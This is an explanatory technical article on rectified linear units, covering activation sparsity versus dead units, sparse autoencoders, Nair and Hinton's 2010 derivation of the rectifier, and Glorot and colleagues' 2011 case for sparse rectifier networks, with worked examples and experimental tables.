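# Rectified Linear Units: Activation Sparsity Without a Penalty, and Units That Never Activate

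## What it means for a unit or a layer to be sparse

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a building block of artificial neural networks that returns its input unchanged if the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. Researchers adopted it for deep networks around 2010, partly because of the zeros. On any given input, some of the units in a layer output zero, and sparse representations, which have few non-zero entries, had been a goal in neuroscience and machine learning for years. The zeros also carry a risk, because a unit that outputs zero on every input contributes nothing and stops learning. Sparsity and permanently inactive units drew attention again in the 2020s with sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to break the internal activity of a language model into pieces a person can interpret.

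People use "sparse" to mean either that few units are on for a given input or that a given unit is on for few inputs. These properties are different, because a layer can have few units on at any one time even if none of its units is selective.

### A unit, its activation function and its gradient

An ordinary neural network consists of layers of units, and the layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. Each hidden unit takes the values x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias b. The result is the unit's pre-activation:

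z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The bias sets how easily the unit turns on. With a bias of −2, the weighted sum has to exceed 2 before z becomes positive. The unit then applies an activation function to z and passes the result, the activation h, to the next layer. Without the activation function, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

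Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, lists the usual choices of activation function. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, runs from −1 to 1. The rectifier, or ReLU, is max(0, z). At z = −3 the sigmoid gives about 0.047, tanh gives about −0.995, and ReLU gives exactly 0. ReLU is zero for every z ≤ 0, while tanh is zero only at z = 0. Softplus, log(1 + e^z), is a smooth relative of ReLU, and at z = −3 it gives about 0.049, which is small but not zero.

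Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which L changes as that weight changes, and each training step moves the weight a little way against it. The chain rule of calculus gives this gradient as a product:

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂h × f′(z) × x₁

The factor ∂L/∂h comes back from the layers above and measures how quickly the loss changes with the unit's output. The factor f′(z) is the slope of the activation function at the pre-activation z, and x₁ is the input multiplied by the weight. For the bias, the last factor is 1.

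ReLU has a slope of 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. The slope is undefined at zero, where software conventionally uses 0. Suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of −0.1. On the input (2, 0.4), its pre-activation is 0.5, so it outputs 0.5. If ∂L/∂h is 0.3, the gradients on the two weights are 0.6 and 0.12, and the gradient on the bias is 0.3. On the input (1, 1), the pre-activation is −0.6, so the output and all three gradients are 0, however large the network's error. A sigmoid unit with the same pre-activation would have a slope of about 0.23, so that input would still change its weights.

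A unit that is off on one input can still learn from others that turn it on. If it is off on every input in the data, its weights get no gradient, and it is usually called a dead unit.

Before 2010, researchers who wanted sparse activations generally had to add a penalty to the loss. Bengio describes the common ones: an L1 penalty, which is a coefficient times the sum of the activations' absolute values; a penalty that makes the biases more negative; and one that pulls each unit's average activation towards a small target such as 0.05. With sigmoid units, these penalties made activations small but not zero, a shortcoming that Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) pointed out for deep models in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*.

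### Inputs against units

Sparsity is easy to count in a ReLU layer because inactive units output exactly zero. For example, suppose layer A has five ReLU units, and we record every unit's activation on each of five inputs.

| Layer A | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Units on (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 2 |
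| Input 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Activation frequency | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | |

A row describes the layer's response to one input. Its L0 is the number of non-zero entries, and its activation sparsity is the fraction of zeros. Here, every row has an L0 of 2 and an activation sparsity of 60%. People usually quote activation sparsity as an average over many inputs. A column describes one unit across the data, and the unit's activation frequency is the fraction of inputs on which it is above zero. Every unit in layer A has a frequency of 40%.

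Layer B contains the same ten positive numbers, pushed to the left.

| Layer B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Units on (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Activation frequency | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | |

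In layer B, the L0 is still 2 on every input and the activation sparsity is still 60%, but units 3, 4 and 5 are now dead, at least on these inputs, and units 1 and 2 are always on. A unit that is on for all or nearly all inputs is called dense. Each input to layer A turns on a different pair of units, so the five inputs can be told apart just by which units are on. In layer B the same pair is on every time, so that pattern carries no information about the input. Because no unit switches on or off between inputs, layer B acts as a linear map on this data.

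The two averages agree because averaging the fraction of non-zero entries over either rows or columns gives the fraction for the whole table. Average activation sparsity is therefore one minus the average activation frequency, for any layer and any data. Neither average shows how the activity is spread over the units.

This is easy to miss because the names in the literature are misleading. Neuroscientists speak of "population sparsity" when few units respond to an input and "lifetime sparsity" when a unit responds to few inputs. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) defines lifetime sparsity as the average fraction of samples on which a neuron is inactive, meaning that its activation is below a small cut-off in size. Averaged over all the neurons in a layer, this is the share of inactive entries in the table, which is 60% for both layer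 A and layer B. The paper also scores how concentrated each neuron's activity is across samples, which is closer to what is needed here.

In *Sparse Filtering*, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues handled the problem by adding a third requirement. Besides wanting each example to have few active features and each feature to be active on few examples, they wanted "high dispersal", meaning that the mean squared activation should be roughly the same for every feature. They argue that sparse rows and high dispersal together are enough to produce sparse columns, because if the table is mostly zeros and the zeros are spread about evenly across the features, every feature must have many of them. In layer A the mean squares are uneven, running from 0.23 to 0.98, but every unit is active on some examples. Layer B has sparse rows but lacks high dispersal, since its mean squares are 0.99, 1.72 and three zeros.

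Controlling only the columns, or how often each unit fires, doesn't work either. Suppose all five units fire only on inputs 1 and 2. Each has an activation frequency of 40%, as in layer A, but the L0 is 5 on those two inputs and 0 on the other three. The older target-rate penalties allowed this because they acted on each unit's average over the training set. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for low-level Local Image Descriptors* (2013), which used such a penalty, describes sparse codes for individual inputs as a hoped-for result. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) states that the penalty does not guarantee them.

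Trained networks show milder versions of both patterns, which a single sparsity figure for each layer would mostly hide. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) studied a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, whose inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). During training, the first layer, layer 0, came to use substantially fewer hidden units overall, but the number it used per token did not fall to match. Its units therefore fired often, with the unit at the 65th percentile firing on at least 31% of the tokens in a sequence. The last two layers, 4 and 5, were more like layer A. They used about 28,200 and 31,300 units per batch, but even the units at the 90th percentile fired on only 3.7% and 6.9% of tokens.

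### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input x into a hidden representation, a decoder turns that representation into an estimate x̂ of the input, and training reduces the reconstruction loss, usually the squared distance between x and x̂. If the hidden layer is at least as large as the input, the network can simply copy the input without learning a useful representation. Preventing this requires a further restriction, such as a limit on how many hidden units may be active.

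In a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, the input x is itself a vector of activations, taken from some layer of another network as it processes one token. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in slightly lighter notation is:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line is the encoder, an ordinary layer of ReLU units with weights W and biases b. The second is the decoder, which expands to x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of D. Each column is a direction in the space of x, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of those directions plus a fixed offset c. Researchers call the set of columns a dictionary, a term from the older field of sparse coding. The third line adds the reconstruction loss to an L1 penalty on f, weighted by λ. A larger λ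 produces more zeros in f but a worse reconstruction.

The decoder has no ReLU because a rectified output unit that gives zero for a nonzero target also has zero slope, so no gradient flows back to correct the error. Glorot and colleagues had already encountered this problem in their 2011 autoencoders.

The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than x has entries, often many times more. The reason for this is a hypothesis that the layer under study represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, in that case, a method that returns at most one direction per dimension returns too few to represent each feature separately. They call the hidden units of an SAE "latents" rather than "features", because the SAE is meant to help determine whether a latent matches anything the network represents.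 The experimenter picks the number of latents, so a dictionary with a million latents is not evidence of a million features.

The sparsity term is meant to produce a small L0, and the L1 penalty is a stand-in for it. The codes (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both have an L1 norm of 3, but their L0 values are 1 and 3. L0 is hard to penalize directly because it counts nonzero values. A small change in an active value leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero, and finding the exact optimum is intractable in general. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes L1 as the classical convex relaxation of that problem. L1 has a usable gradient, but penalizing it shrinks every active value, including those that should be large. Work by He and colleagues penalizes L0 instead, using a substitute derivative and an activation function called JumpReLU that has a learned threshold for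 each latent.

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the L0 directly, without the penalty. Given the pre-activations 2.0, 0.3, −1.1 and 1.4, ReLU keeps the three positive values, while TopK with k = 2 keeps only 2.0 and 1.4. Makhzani and Frey introduced the rule for autoencoders, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to language models, with the reconstruction error as the main training loss. The gradient of that error flows back only through the k selected latents, so a latent that is never selected receives none of it, like a ReLU unit that is always off.

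All three devices act on rows. Layers A and B have the same L0 and the same L1 norm on every input, and either could be the output of TopK with k = 2. The sparsity term is therefore the same for both, so if an SAE ends up more like A than B, the reconstruction term must be the cause.

At realistic sizes, the same average sparsity can result from very different patterns of activity across latents. He and colleagues trained some SAEs with about 16,000 latents and a target L0 of 80, so about 0.5% of the latents are on for a typical token, and the average latent is on for about 0.5% of tokens. Both figures would be the same if 80 latents were always on and the other 15,920 were always off. Nobody expects that extreme, but Gao and colleagues found that without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents could die, meaning they had not fired in 10 million tokens. If 90% of the 16,000 latents died and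 L0 stayed at 80, the remaining 1,600 would each be on for an average of 5% of tokens, and the reported sparsity would still be 99.5%.

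## How Nair and Hinton derived the rectified unit in 2010

Nair and Hinton (2010) wanted hidden units that could carry more information than a binary value. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, they derived the rectifier as an easily computed approximation to a large group of binary units.

Rectification predated Nair and Hinton's paper. In *Digital selection and analogue amplification coexist in a cortex-inspired silicon circuit* (2000), Hahnloser and colleagues proposed that the cortex digitally selects a set of active neurons and lets those neurons respond in a graded way. This is also a fair description of a ReLU layer. In computer vision, Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tried several rectifying functions, including max(0, z), in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009). Nair and Hinton cite their finding that rectification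 improved recognition, and add a probabilistic account of where the function might come from and a direct comparison with binary units.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM, is a two-layer network that learns, without labels, to assign high probability to data like its training set. The visible units hold the data, such as the pixels of an image, and the hidden units act as feature detectors. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but there are no connections within a layer. Each combination of visible values v and hidden values h has an energy,

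E(v, h) = −Σ aᵢvᵢ − Σ bⱼhⱼ − Σ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

where a and b are biases and w are weights. The probability of the combination is proportional to e^−E, so low energy means high probability. In the original version all units are binary. Given an image, a hidden unit computes its pre-activation z just as in an ordinary network, and then turns on at random with probability σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid.

The usual training method is contrastive divergence. The network samples hidden states for a real image, uses them to reconstruct the image, then recomputes the hidden states from the reconstruction. The weight between a pixel and a hidden unit increases with how often the two are on together for real images and decreases with how often they are on together for reconstructions. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, says that this only crudely approximates the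 gradient of the log probability but works well enough.

In 2010 researchers used RBMs mainly for pre-training. They trained one RBM on the data and a second on the hidden activities of the first, then used the learned weights to initialise an ordinary network, which they trained with labels. Deep networks have since far outperformed RBMs, as di Sarra and Roudi (2026) acknowledge in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, but theorists still study RBMs because they are easier to analyse.

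### From one binary unit to many

A binary hidden unit can convey at most one bit about an image. A binary edge detector is more likely to turn on for a strong edge than for a faint one, but once it is on, its output is the same for both.

An earlier remedy was the binomial unit, which consists of N copies of a binary unit with the same weights and bias. Its output is the number of copies that are on. If each copy turns on with probability p, the average output is Np and the variance is Np(1 − p). The learning rule stays the same, because each copy is still a binary unit. But while p is small, the output grows exponentially with z, which makes learning less stable. Once p is close to 1, nearly all the copies are on and the output can hardly grow. Nair and Hinton tried binomial units and found them no better than binary ones.

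Their modification was to give the copies different thresholds. All copies still share the learned weights and the learned bias, but fixed offsets of −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and so on make each copy harder to turn on than the one before. Nair and Hinton call the result a stepped sigmoid unit. As z rises, the copies come on one after another, roughly one more for each increase of 1 in z. Because the offsets are fixed, the whole set has no more parameters than a single binary unit. The expected number of copies that are on is

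σ(z − 0.5) + σ(z − 1.5) + σ(z − 2.5) + … ≈ log(1 + e^z)

and the right-hand side is softplus. The two sides agree so well because the sigmoid is the slope of softplus, so the area under the sigmoid curve to the left of z is exactly log(1 + e^z). The sum estimates that area using strips of width 1, each as tall as the curve at the middle of the strip.

At z = 3, the first six terms are 0.924, 0.818, 0.622, 0.378, 0.182 and 0.076. They add up to 3.000, and the remaining terms add another 0.047.

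| z | Sum over the copies | Softplus | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.047 | 3.049 | 3 |

The match is worst around z = 0, where the error is about 0.01.

Each copy adds p(1 − p) to the variance. This is the slope of the sigmoid at that copy's input, and the slopes sum to approximately σ(z). The variance therefore approaches 0 when z is very negative and levels off at about 1 when z is large.

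### The shortcut to max(0, z)

Sampling from a stepped sigmoid unit exactly means computing a sigmoid for every copy. To avoid this, Nair and Hinton replaced the whole set with a noisy rectified linear unit, or NReLU:

h = max(0, z + noise)

where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ(z). At z = 3 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.98, so most outputs fall between 2 and 4. At z = −3 the standard deviation is only 0.22, and the noise would have to be nearly 14 standard deviations above its mean to turn the unit on. At z = 0 half of the outputs are zero and the average is about 0.28, well below the stepped sigmoid unit's 0.68. This step is therefore much rougher near the threshold than the step from the sum to softplus.

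When Nair and Hinton went on to train with labels, they dropped the noise, which left max(0, z). The exact zeros come from this simplified form. A stepped sigmoid unit can output zero on a particular draw, when every copy happens to be off, but its average output is positive for every z. A noise-free network of softplus units would have no zeros.

The basis for the noise recipe is not very firm. Hinton's guide, from August 2010, gives the same derivation but uses noise with a variance of 1, and reports that this seems to work fine too. In *Stochastic Neural Networks with Monotonic Activation Functions* (2016), Ravanbakhsh, Póczos and colleagues call the original procedure heuristic. They derive a general rule for smooth, increasing activation functions, in which samples come from a Gaussian centred on the function's value, with a variance equal to its slope. For softplus the slope is σ(z),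 which is the variance Nair and Hinton used. The two methods performed similarly in practice.

Di Sarra and Roudi instead define a rectified hidden unit through the energy. They give the unit a quadratic energy term and forbid negative values, so its value follows a Gaussian centred on z with the negative part cut off. The most likely value is max(0, z), but the average at z = 0 is about 0.80, and the probability of drawing exactly zero is zero. So two models called ReLU RBMs can differ in whether their sampled hidden values include any zeros.

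### Brightness and linear pieces

Nair and Hinton gave two further reasons to like the rectifier. One is that, without a bias, its output scales with the brightness of the input. For example, a rectified unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and no bias outputs 0.6 on the input (2, 0.4), and 1.2 if both inputs double. A binary unit with the same weights would only go from a 65% chance of being on to a 77% chance. If the rectified unit has a bias of −0.1, the outputs are 0.5 and 1.1, so doubling the inputs no longer doubles the output, and at a tenth of the original brightness the unit outputs 0.

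Multiplying every pixel by the same positive number cannot change the sign of a zero-bias unit's pre-activation, so units that are off stay off and the outputs of the rest scale with the image. The same holds for every later layer. Nair and Hinton call this intensity equivariance, and it holds exactly only with zero biases and no noise. They compared two faces using the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, which ignores the vectors' lengths, so brightening a photograph would not change the result. Dividing each image by its total brightness would not have worked, because a bright spot in the background would then alter the features of the face.

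The property is still useful in image denoising. In *Net2Net* (2025), scaling a noisy image before denoising it with DRUNet, a network without biases, gave almost the same result as scaling the denoised image. The average structural similarity between the two results was 0.9986, where 1 means identical.

The other reason is geometric. If the data are points on a sphere around the origin, a zero-bias unit cuts the sphere in half along a plane through the centre. The unit is off on one half, and on the other its activation grows with distance from the plane. Three such planes can cut an ordinary sphere into 8 regions, and N planes can make 2^N regions if the sphere has at least N dimensions. Within each region the same units are active, so the layer is linear there. Each region has a different linear model, but all the models share one set of weights. The models meet without jumps because each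 unit switches on or off where its output is zero.

A conventional mixture model needs a separate component for every combination, so if it needs 50 components to model images of single digits, it needs 2,500 for pairs of independent digits. With rectified units, combining the units used for each digit is enough to multiply the number of regions.

This argument depends on units that switch between inputs, since a unit that is always on or always off within the data doesn't divide the data. It doesn't depend on few units being on. In Nair and Hinton's picture, every unit is on for half of the sphere.

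In *Annealing Gaussian into ReLU*, Li, Ravanbakhsh and Póczos (2016) showed that an RBM with leaky ReLU units, which have a small positive slope below zero where ordinary ReLUs are flat, can fail to define a valid probability distribution. If the weights are too large, the total probability over some regions can be infinite, and training can then diverge. According to the paper, earlier researchers had ignored this problem because they used ReLU RBMs mainly for pre-training, where a valid distribution is not the final goal.

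### The experiments

The first test used Jittered-Cluttered NORB, a set of stereo images of toys against cluttered backgrounds. The task is to classify the central object as a human, an animal, a car, a plane or a truck, or to detect that there is none. Nair and Hinton shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels for each eye. The full training set had 291,600 cases, and the test set had 58,320 cases with toys that were not in the training set. The networks had 4,000 units in the first hidden layer and 2,000 in the second, if there was one.

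| Hidden layers | Pre-training | Error, rectified units | Error, binary units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| One | Yes | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Two | None | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| Two | First layer only | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Two | Both layers | 15.2% | 18.8% |

Rectified units did better in every row. With so many test images, gaps of 2 to 6 percentage points are too large to be sampling noise, though there were only five test toys per class. Rectified units without pre-training even beat binary units with it, with an error of 17.8% against 18.7%. That result doesn't depend on the derivation, because a network without pre-training was never an RBM. It compares activation functions in an ordinary classifier. Pre-training also helped rectified units less, cutting their one-layer error by 1.3 points, compared with 4.3 for binary units.

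None of these networks was close to the best available. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had already reached 7.2% error, or 5.9% with a different classifier on top. Nair and Hinton point out that their own images were much smaller and that their networks' design did not account for how pixels are arranged.

The second test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Nair and Hinton left out the hidden biases to get exact equivariance. With pre-training, accuracy was 80.7% for rectified units and 77.8% for binary units, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.1 points across five splits of the data. Without pre-training, accuracy was 79.3% and 77.7%, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 0.7 points. Nair and Hinton judged the spread too large for firm conclusions, so the main evidence for rectified units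 came from NORB.

### How often the units fired

Nair and Hinton also plotted a histogram of how often each of the 4,000 hidden units in the NORB RBM was active on the training images. They were looking for units that were always on, and therefore purely linear, and found none.

The histogram had three peaks, which corresponded to different kinds of feature. Units near 0.2 were mostly Gabor-like filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular orientation and position. Units near 0.6 were point filters, which roughly copy a single pixel. Units in a smaller peak between 0.4 and 0.5 were mostly filters that cover more of the image. Only about a quarter of all the features were Gabor-like. On the face images, the histogram had a single peak and there were almost no point filters, so the pattern depended on the data as well as the activation function.

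Activation at these frequencies is not very sparse. Nair and Hinton give no average, but peaks at 0.2 and 0.6 suggest that a typical image turned on between a third and a half of the units. The histogram doesn't show how much that number varied from image to image, or which units fired together. Nair and Hinton also don't discuss units that never fire, which would appear at zero.

Hinton's guide recommends displaying hidden units' activity as a grey-scale grid, with one axis for the units and the other for training cases, so that an unused unit or an unusually active case shows up as a line. To make binary units sparse, the guide advises a penalty that pushes each unit's activation rate toward a target between 0.01 and 0.1, partly because rarely active units are easier to interpret. Hinton adds that a target of 0.5 makes sense if the only aim is to revive units that are never active and suppress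 units that are always active. The guide's passage on rectified units doesn't mention sparsity, and Nair and Hinton don't offer it as a reason to use them. Glorot and colleagues argued for rectified units on that basis in 2011.

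## The 2011 argument that rectifier networks are sparse by nature

Glorot and colleagues argued that rectifiers naturally make deep networks sparse, and that this is a reason to use them. Most neurons in the cortex are inactive at any moment. Similarly, about half of a rectifier layer's outputs are exactly zero before training starts. Sparse representations also have advantages over dense ones. The zeros don't prevent learning, because gradients still pass through the active units.

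Each of these steps has some support, but the sparsity figures the paper uses as evidence come from networks trained with an L1 penalty on their activations, so they don't show how sparse a rectifier network becomes without that penalty.

### The comparison with cortex

Every sigmoid unit in a network with small initial weights outputs about 0.5, half its maximum, on every input. Glorot and colleagues considered this biologically implausible because an estimated 1 to 4% of neurons are active at the same time, a figure they took from Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003).

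Lennie calculated how many neurons the cortex has enough energy to keep active, rather than counting active neurons. A spike, the electrical pulse with which a neuron signals, uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier. After the energy needed to keep cells alive and ready, enough remains for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, only 1 in 312 neurons can send one at a time, and only if all the others are silent. For visual cortex under strong stimulation, the estimate is higher, between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25. The range of 1 to 4% comes instead from a model by Attwell and Laughlin, and is the most energy-efficient share of active neurons for a group that has to represent between 100 and 1,000 distinct things.

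The share of neurons that count as active also depends on the time window. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* puts the brain's average rate at about 1 spike per second, which leaves 99.9% of neurons silent in any given millisecond. Over 200 milliseconds, the same rate would allow up to 20% of neurons to fire. A ReLU's output corresponds to a firing rate, which is defined only over a period of time, so biology doesn't supply a single number for a layer to match. It does support the general claim that few neurons are strongly active at once, and a layer with half its units active doesn't fit that description.

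The shape of the ReLU function also resembles a common model of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which the firing rate is zero until the input current passes a threshold and then rises. If one pattern drives a tanh unit strongly positive, the opposite pattern drives it equally strongly negative, whereas a ReLU outputs zero for the opposite pattern, as the model neuron does. A ReLU's output has no maximum, but cortical neurons rarely reach their maximum firing rate. Glorot and colleagues acknowledged that a rectifier network may need twice as many units where the data vary symmetrically in both directions.

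### Why half the outputs start at zero

Glorot and colleagues state the 50% figure without deriving it, but it follows from symmetry. If a unit has a fixed, nonzero input and zero bias, its pre-activation z is the weighted sum of its inputs. When the weights are drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of every weight gives an equally likely set of weights and changes z to −z. Positive and negative values of z are therefore equally likely. With continuous weights, z is almost never exactly zero, so each sign has a probability of one half, and the ReLU outputs zero half of the time. The inputs don't need to be symmetric, so the result also holds in the second and third layers, whose inputs come from other ReLUs.

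The same symmetry has a cost, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out. Setting half of the values to zero removes half of the signal's mean square:

E[h²] = ½ Var(z)

In the backward pass, the zeros also halve the variance of the gradient at each layer. The usual initialization at the time assumed linear units, so it did not compensate. The variance falls by a factor of 8 over 3 layers, which is tolerable, but by a factor of about a billion over 30 layers. With that initialization, a 22-layer network still learned, but a 30-layer network stalled completely. He, Zhang and colleagues doubled the variance of the weights, giving them a standard deviation of √(2/n) for a unit with n inputs, and the 30-layer network trained.

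A bias breaks the symmetry. If the weights are Gaussian, z has a normal distribution with mean b and some variance q, and the probability of a zero is

P(h = 0) = Φ(−b/√q)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

| Bias, in standard deviations of z | Expected share of zeros |
|---|---|
| +1 | 15.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| −0.5 | 69.1% |
| −1 | 84.1% |
| −1.28 | 90.0% |
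| −2 | 97.7% |

For only 1 to 4% of units to be on, the bias would have to be between 1.75 and 2.33 standard deviations below zero. *Does Preprocessing Help Training Over-parameterized Neural Networks?* (2021) uses a simpler upper bound on the chance that a unit fires, exp(−t²/2) for a threshold of t standard deviations. The bound is loose at moderate thresholds. At t = 2 it gives 13.5%, while the true figure is 2.3%.

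The initial sparsity is therefore easy to choose by hand. Price, Daultry Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations*, did so by shifting the ReLU's threshold, which has the same effect on the zeros as a negative bias, and found that very deep networks then mostly failed to train. With an ordinary zero-bias ReLU, half of the units are on whatever the signal's size. With a shifted threshold, a slightly larger signal also turns more units on, so the output grows more than in proportion to the signal. The next layer amplifies the excess again, so small random fluctuations can grow exponentially. Price and colleagues fixed this by capping each unit's output, and their fully connected networks then kept full accuracy with up to 85% zeros. Dent and Tanner (2026), in *How Controlling the Variance can Improve Training Stability of Sparsely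 Activated DNNs*, reached 90% by also starting with a larger variance of z.

*Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (2023) describes a 6-layer network with large negative starting biases, in which activations shrank from layer to layer until the gradients vanished. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over a batch of examples, fixed this. More negative biases then gave more zero activations with only a marginal loss of accuracy on handwritten digits.

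The 50% is the probability, over random weights, that a unit is on for a given input, and a particular unit may be on for far more or far less than half of the inputs. Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, showed this in wide networks with the initialization of He, Zhang and colleagues. In the first layer, a unit's pre-activation varies about as much across inputs as across random draws of the weights. By layer 50, most units have a large positive or negative average pre-activation and vary little around it. About half of them are on for nearly every input and half are off for nearly every input, so the layer is 50% sparse but its units barely discriminate between inputs. The effect builds up slowly with depth, so it would have been much weaker in the networks of 2011, which had two or three hidden layers.

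### The advantages claimed for sparse codes

Glorot and colleagues give several reasons to want zeros in a representation. The best known is disentangling, or separating the independent causes of variation in the data, such as the identity of an object and the lighting. In a dense representation, almost any change to the input alters almost every entry. If a representation is sparse and also robust to small changes, a small change leaves nearly the same set of units on. Sparsity does not guarantee this robustness, because a ReLU whose pre-activation is close to zero can switch on or off with a tiny change to the input. Whether the zeros in trained networks separate the causes of variation has to be tested by experiment.

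"Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks" also points out that inputs differ in how much information they contain. In a ReLU layer, 50 units can be active for a simple image and 300 for a complicated one, whereas in a tanh layer nearly all units are active for every input. A TopK layer lacks this potential advantage because it fixes the number of active units.

The case for linear separability is weaker because it supports wide layers rather than sparse activations. Glorot and colleagues say that sparse representations are more likely to let a flat boundary separate the classes, simply because the information is represented in a high-dimensional space. But the number of dimensions is the number of units, so a dense tanh layer with 1,000 units has as many dimensions as a sparse rectifier layer of the same width.

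The last advantage is that a sparse code can represent far more items than a code that gives each item its own unit. With 1,000 units, turning on one at a time gives 1,000 patterns, while turning on three at a time gives about 166 million. The number of patterns keeps rising until half the units are on. Glorot and colleagues also warn that too much sparsity reduces a model's effective capacity, so a case for sparsity well above 50% has to rest on the other advantages.

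There is also a saving in computation. A rectifier needs no exponential function, and software can in principle skip the zeros.

### Learning through the zeros

Researchers had good reason to expect the zeros to hinder training, since a unit that is off passes no gradient back. The gradient reaches a weight in an early layer along many paths through the network, and on each path it is multiplied by the slope of every unit it passes through. A path contributes nothing if any ReLU on it is off, but if all of them are on, every slope is 1 and the activation functions don't shrink the gradient. A sigmoid unit's slope is never exactly zero, but it is at most 0.25, so three sigmoid units in a row shrink the gradient at least 64-fold.

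Glorot and colleagues hypothesized that hard zeros do no harm as long as some units in each layer are on. They also suggested that zeros might help, because credit and blame for the output go only to the units that are on.

To test this, they compared rectifiers with tanh and with softplus, whose slope is always positive, on four image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs in 10 classes, and NISTP contains distorted characters in 62 classes, with almost 82 million training examples. NORB is the set of cluttered toy images that Nair and Hinton had used. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, except on NORB, where they copied Nair and Hinton's two layers of 4,000 and 2,000 units.

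In half of the runs, they first pre-trained each layer as a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild an input from a damaged copy. They damaged the images by setting each pixel to zero with a probability of 25%. They also multiplied the outputs of half of the units by −1 to keep each layer's average activation near zero. This doesn't affect which outputs are zero.

| Test error | MNIST | CIFAR10 | NISTP | NORB |
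|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier, pre-trained | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |
| Tanh, pre-trained | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| Softplus, pre-trained | 1.17% | 49.52% | 33.27% | 19.19% |
| Rectifier, no pre-training | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| Tanh, no pre-training | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Softplus, no pre-training | 1.77% | 53.20% | 35.48% | 17.68% |

Without pre-training, the rectifier had the lowest error on all four datasets. Its margin over tanh was only 14 images out of 10,000 on MNIST, but about 4 percentage points on NISTP and 3 on NORB. With pre-training, the results were mixed, and softplus was slightly better than the rectifier on MNIST and CIFAR10.

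Pre-training made little difference to rectifiers on the two larger datasets, where it raised the error by 0.22 and 0.06 points. It still helped a little on MNIST and CIFAR10. This result mattered most at the time because deep networks had until then seemed to need pre-training. The result held only with plenty of labels. When Glorot and colleagues trained on small labelled fractions of NORB, pre-training helped rectifiers a great deal, and the benefit disappeared as the labelled set grew.

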